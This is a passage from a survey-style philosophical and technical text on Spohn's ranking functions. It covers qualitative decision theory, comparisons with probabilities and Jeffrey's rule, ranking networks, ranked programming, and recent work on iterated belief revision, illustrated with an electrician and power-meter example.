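A rank gives only the rough size of a probability, which is often not enough to make a decision. Suppose an electrician wants to touch a wire, and P=on has rank 2. Switching off the circuit first would mean a walk to the fuse box. If ranks stand for powers of 0.1, rank 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. If the electrician considers a shock as bad as 300 walks, touching the wire is as bad on average as 0.3 to 3 walks, so the rank does not determine whether the walk is worthwhile.

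Advocates of ranks have replied with qualitative theories of utility. Judea Pearl's 1993 work on conditional oughts also measures good and bad outcomes by order of magnitude. A loss of order (1/ε)ᵘ at rank k counts as a loss of order u − k. With ε = 0.1, a shock as bad as 300 walks has order 2, so at rank 2 the risk has order 0, the same as the walk, and the two options tie. If the shock were as bad as several thousand walks, its order would be at least 3, and switching off would be the better option. The theory can therefore settle a choice only when the stakes differ greatly.

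Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy proposed another theory in 2000, with axioms modelled on ordinary expected utility. A person values each outcome by comparing it with a gamble between the best and the worst outcome, at least one of which must have rank 0. Here the best outcome is finishing the job without a walk, and the worst is a shock. Suppose the electrician considers the walk as good as a gamble in which the best outcome has rank 0 and the shock has rank 3. Touching the wire is then worse than the walk, because it gives the shock a rank of 2. If the electrician had considered the walk as good as a gamble in which the shock has rank 1, touching the wire would be better.

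These theories refute the objection that ranks cannot guide action, but they inherit the errors that come from taking minima. For example, they treat a job on 50 separate circuits as no more dangerous than work on a single wire. Adding coefficients would restore the odds, but the electrician would then be using probabilities again.

### The finite-rank objection

The main objection to ranks is that they handle surprising evidence only because Spohn gives every possible event a finite rank, and that giving every possible event a positive probability, whether real or infinitesimal, would solve the same problem.

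Repeated revision is a fair test because Spohn designed his theory to handle it. We can retell the story of the hasty glance, the lit lamp and the careful second look with probabilities. We replace each of the eight starting ranks k with a weight of 0.01ᵏ, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and apply Jeffrey's rule three times, once for each observation. The hasty glance gives M=on a probability of 0.01², and each of the other two observations gives the alternative it rejects a probability of 0.01³.

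| Evidence so far | Belief about the power, by ranks | Probability of P=on |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.667 |
| M=off | off, firmness 1 | 0.020 |
| Then L=on | on, firmness 1 | 0.990 |
| Then M=on | on, firmness 3 | 0.999999 |

Positive real probabilities handle every step, including the return to M=on, and agree with the ranks at each one. Infinite ranks are also as permanent as zero probabilities, which Hunter proves for states that an action has made impossible. The objection is therefore correct for a finite network.

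Ranks have an advantage over real-valued probabilities when there are uncountably many outcomes, since every outcome can still have a finite rank. Spohn now allows finite ranks to be any non-negative real number. In the height example, let the prior rank of a height h be 2(h − 1.7)² and let the reading of 2.0 m add 50(h − 2.0)². The sum is lowest at 1.988 m, which is also the mean that Bayes' rule gives. If belief requires a firmness above 2, the person believes the height is within about 0.2 m of 1.988 m. No step involves dividing by zero or choosing a density.

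The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox does not arise for such a ranking either. To condition on X + Y = 0, one subtracts the lowest rank on that line from the rank of each of its points, and the result is the same if one describes the line by the ratio Y/X. But someone has to assign the ranks first, and here they are the negated exponents of two normal densities, which change with the choice of variable. In Myrvold's example, ranks taken from the density of X would make 1/4 and 3/4 equally credible, while ranks taken from the density of Y would make 3/4 more credible. Infinitesimal probabilities can also be positive everywhere, though they require the elaborate constructions described earlier.

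The objection also leaves Spohn's account of plain belief untouched.

### Networks, programs and recent work on repeated revision

Some researchers have tried to spare designers from assigning whole-number ranks themselves. Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed a method that builds a ranking from conditionals of the form "if A, then normally B". Each conditional has a penalty, and the rank of a world is the sum of the penalties for the conditionals it violates. The penalties must be large enough to make every conditional true in the ranking. Christian Eichhorn and Kern-Isberner used this method to fill in the tables of ranking networks when a designer has only partial information.

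For the power network, five conditionals might be enough: the power is normally on; if it is on, the meter normally shows "on" and the light is normally on; if it is off, the meter normally shows "off" and the light is normally off. A penalty of 1 for each makes them all true. Given M=off and L=on, the power being on violates only the conditional about the meter, while the power being off violates two, so the method yields a belief of firmness 1 that the power is on. Raising the penalty for a wrong meter to 3 would keep all five conditionals true but reverse this answer. Choosing the smallest penalties is therefore like Laplace smoothing, because both use a default where nobody has made the comparison that decides the answer.

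Tjitze Rienstra's ranked programming adds ranks to ordinary code. A ranked program makes a normal choice or, at a stated rank, an exceptional one, where a probabilistic program would draw a random value. The ranks add up along each run. An observation removes the runs that conflict with it and subtracts the lowest remaining rank from the others. The program has an answer for M=off and L=on if the programmer includes two exceptions, that the meter is wrong (rank 1) and that the light has its own supply (rank 2), but it has no answer without them.

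Theorists have also continued to study repeated belief change. Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues (2017) developed methods of repeated contraction for ranking functions, based on the principle that each change should preserve a person's conditional beliefs as far as possible. Most other work on the subject still uses orderings.

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares methods of revising a credibility ordering by which states of belief they can reach. Liberatore calls a method fully plastic if it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of revisions. Lexicographic revision, which moves all the situations that fit the new information ahead of the rest, can never make two situations equally credible if they were not already. Radical revision can make some situations permanently impossible.

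Liberatore does not consider ranks, but Spohn's rule passes this test when there are finitely many worlds and all ranks are finite. One can first bring every world to rank 0 by giving up, one world at a time, the belief that it is not actual. One can then raise each world to its intended rank by coming to disbelieve it to that degree. Jeffrey's rule passes a matching test for strictly positive probabilities, since it can adjust the odds between one world and each of the others in turn. Ordinary conditioning fails because it can never restore a world that it has eliminated.

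Other researchers want the theory to determine the result of each revision. Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, point out that the usual postulates permit many different revision methods. Programs that manage city traffic could therefore start with the same beliefs, receive the same news and still end up disagreeing. Meng and colleagues represent both the old beliefs and the new evidence as preferences between sets of worlds, and add postulates that leave exactly one possible result. Spohn's rule also gives one result, but only after someone has chosen a number for the firmness of the evidence. Meng and colleagues' method needs no such number, but with finitely many worlds there are only finitely many such systems of preferences, so they cannot keep count of an unlimited number of reports like Alice's and Eve's.

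In their August 2026 survey, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals find a wide gap between these theories and working systems. Exact revision under the AGM theory is intractable in the worst case, and the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain the required orderings from users, data or experts. Anyone choosing ranks for a network has the same problem of how to obtain them.
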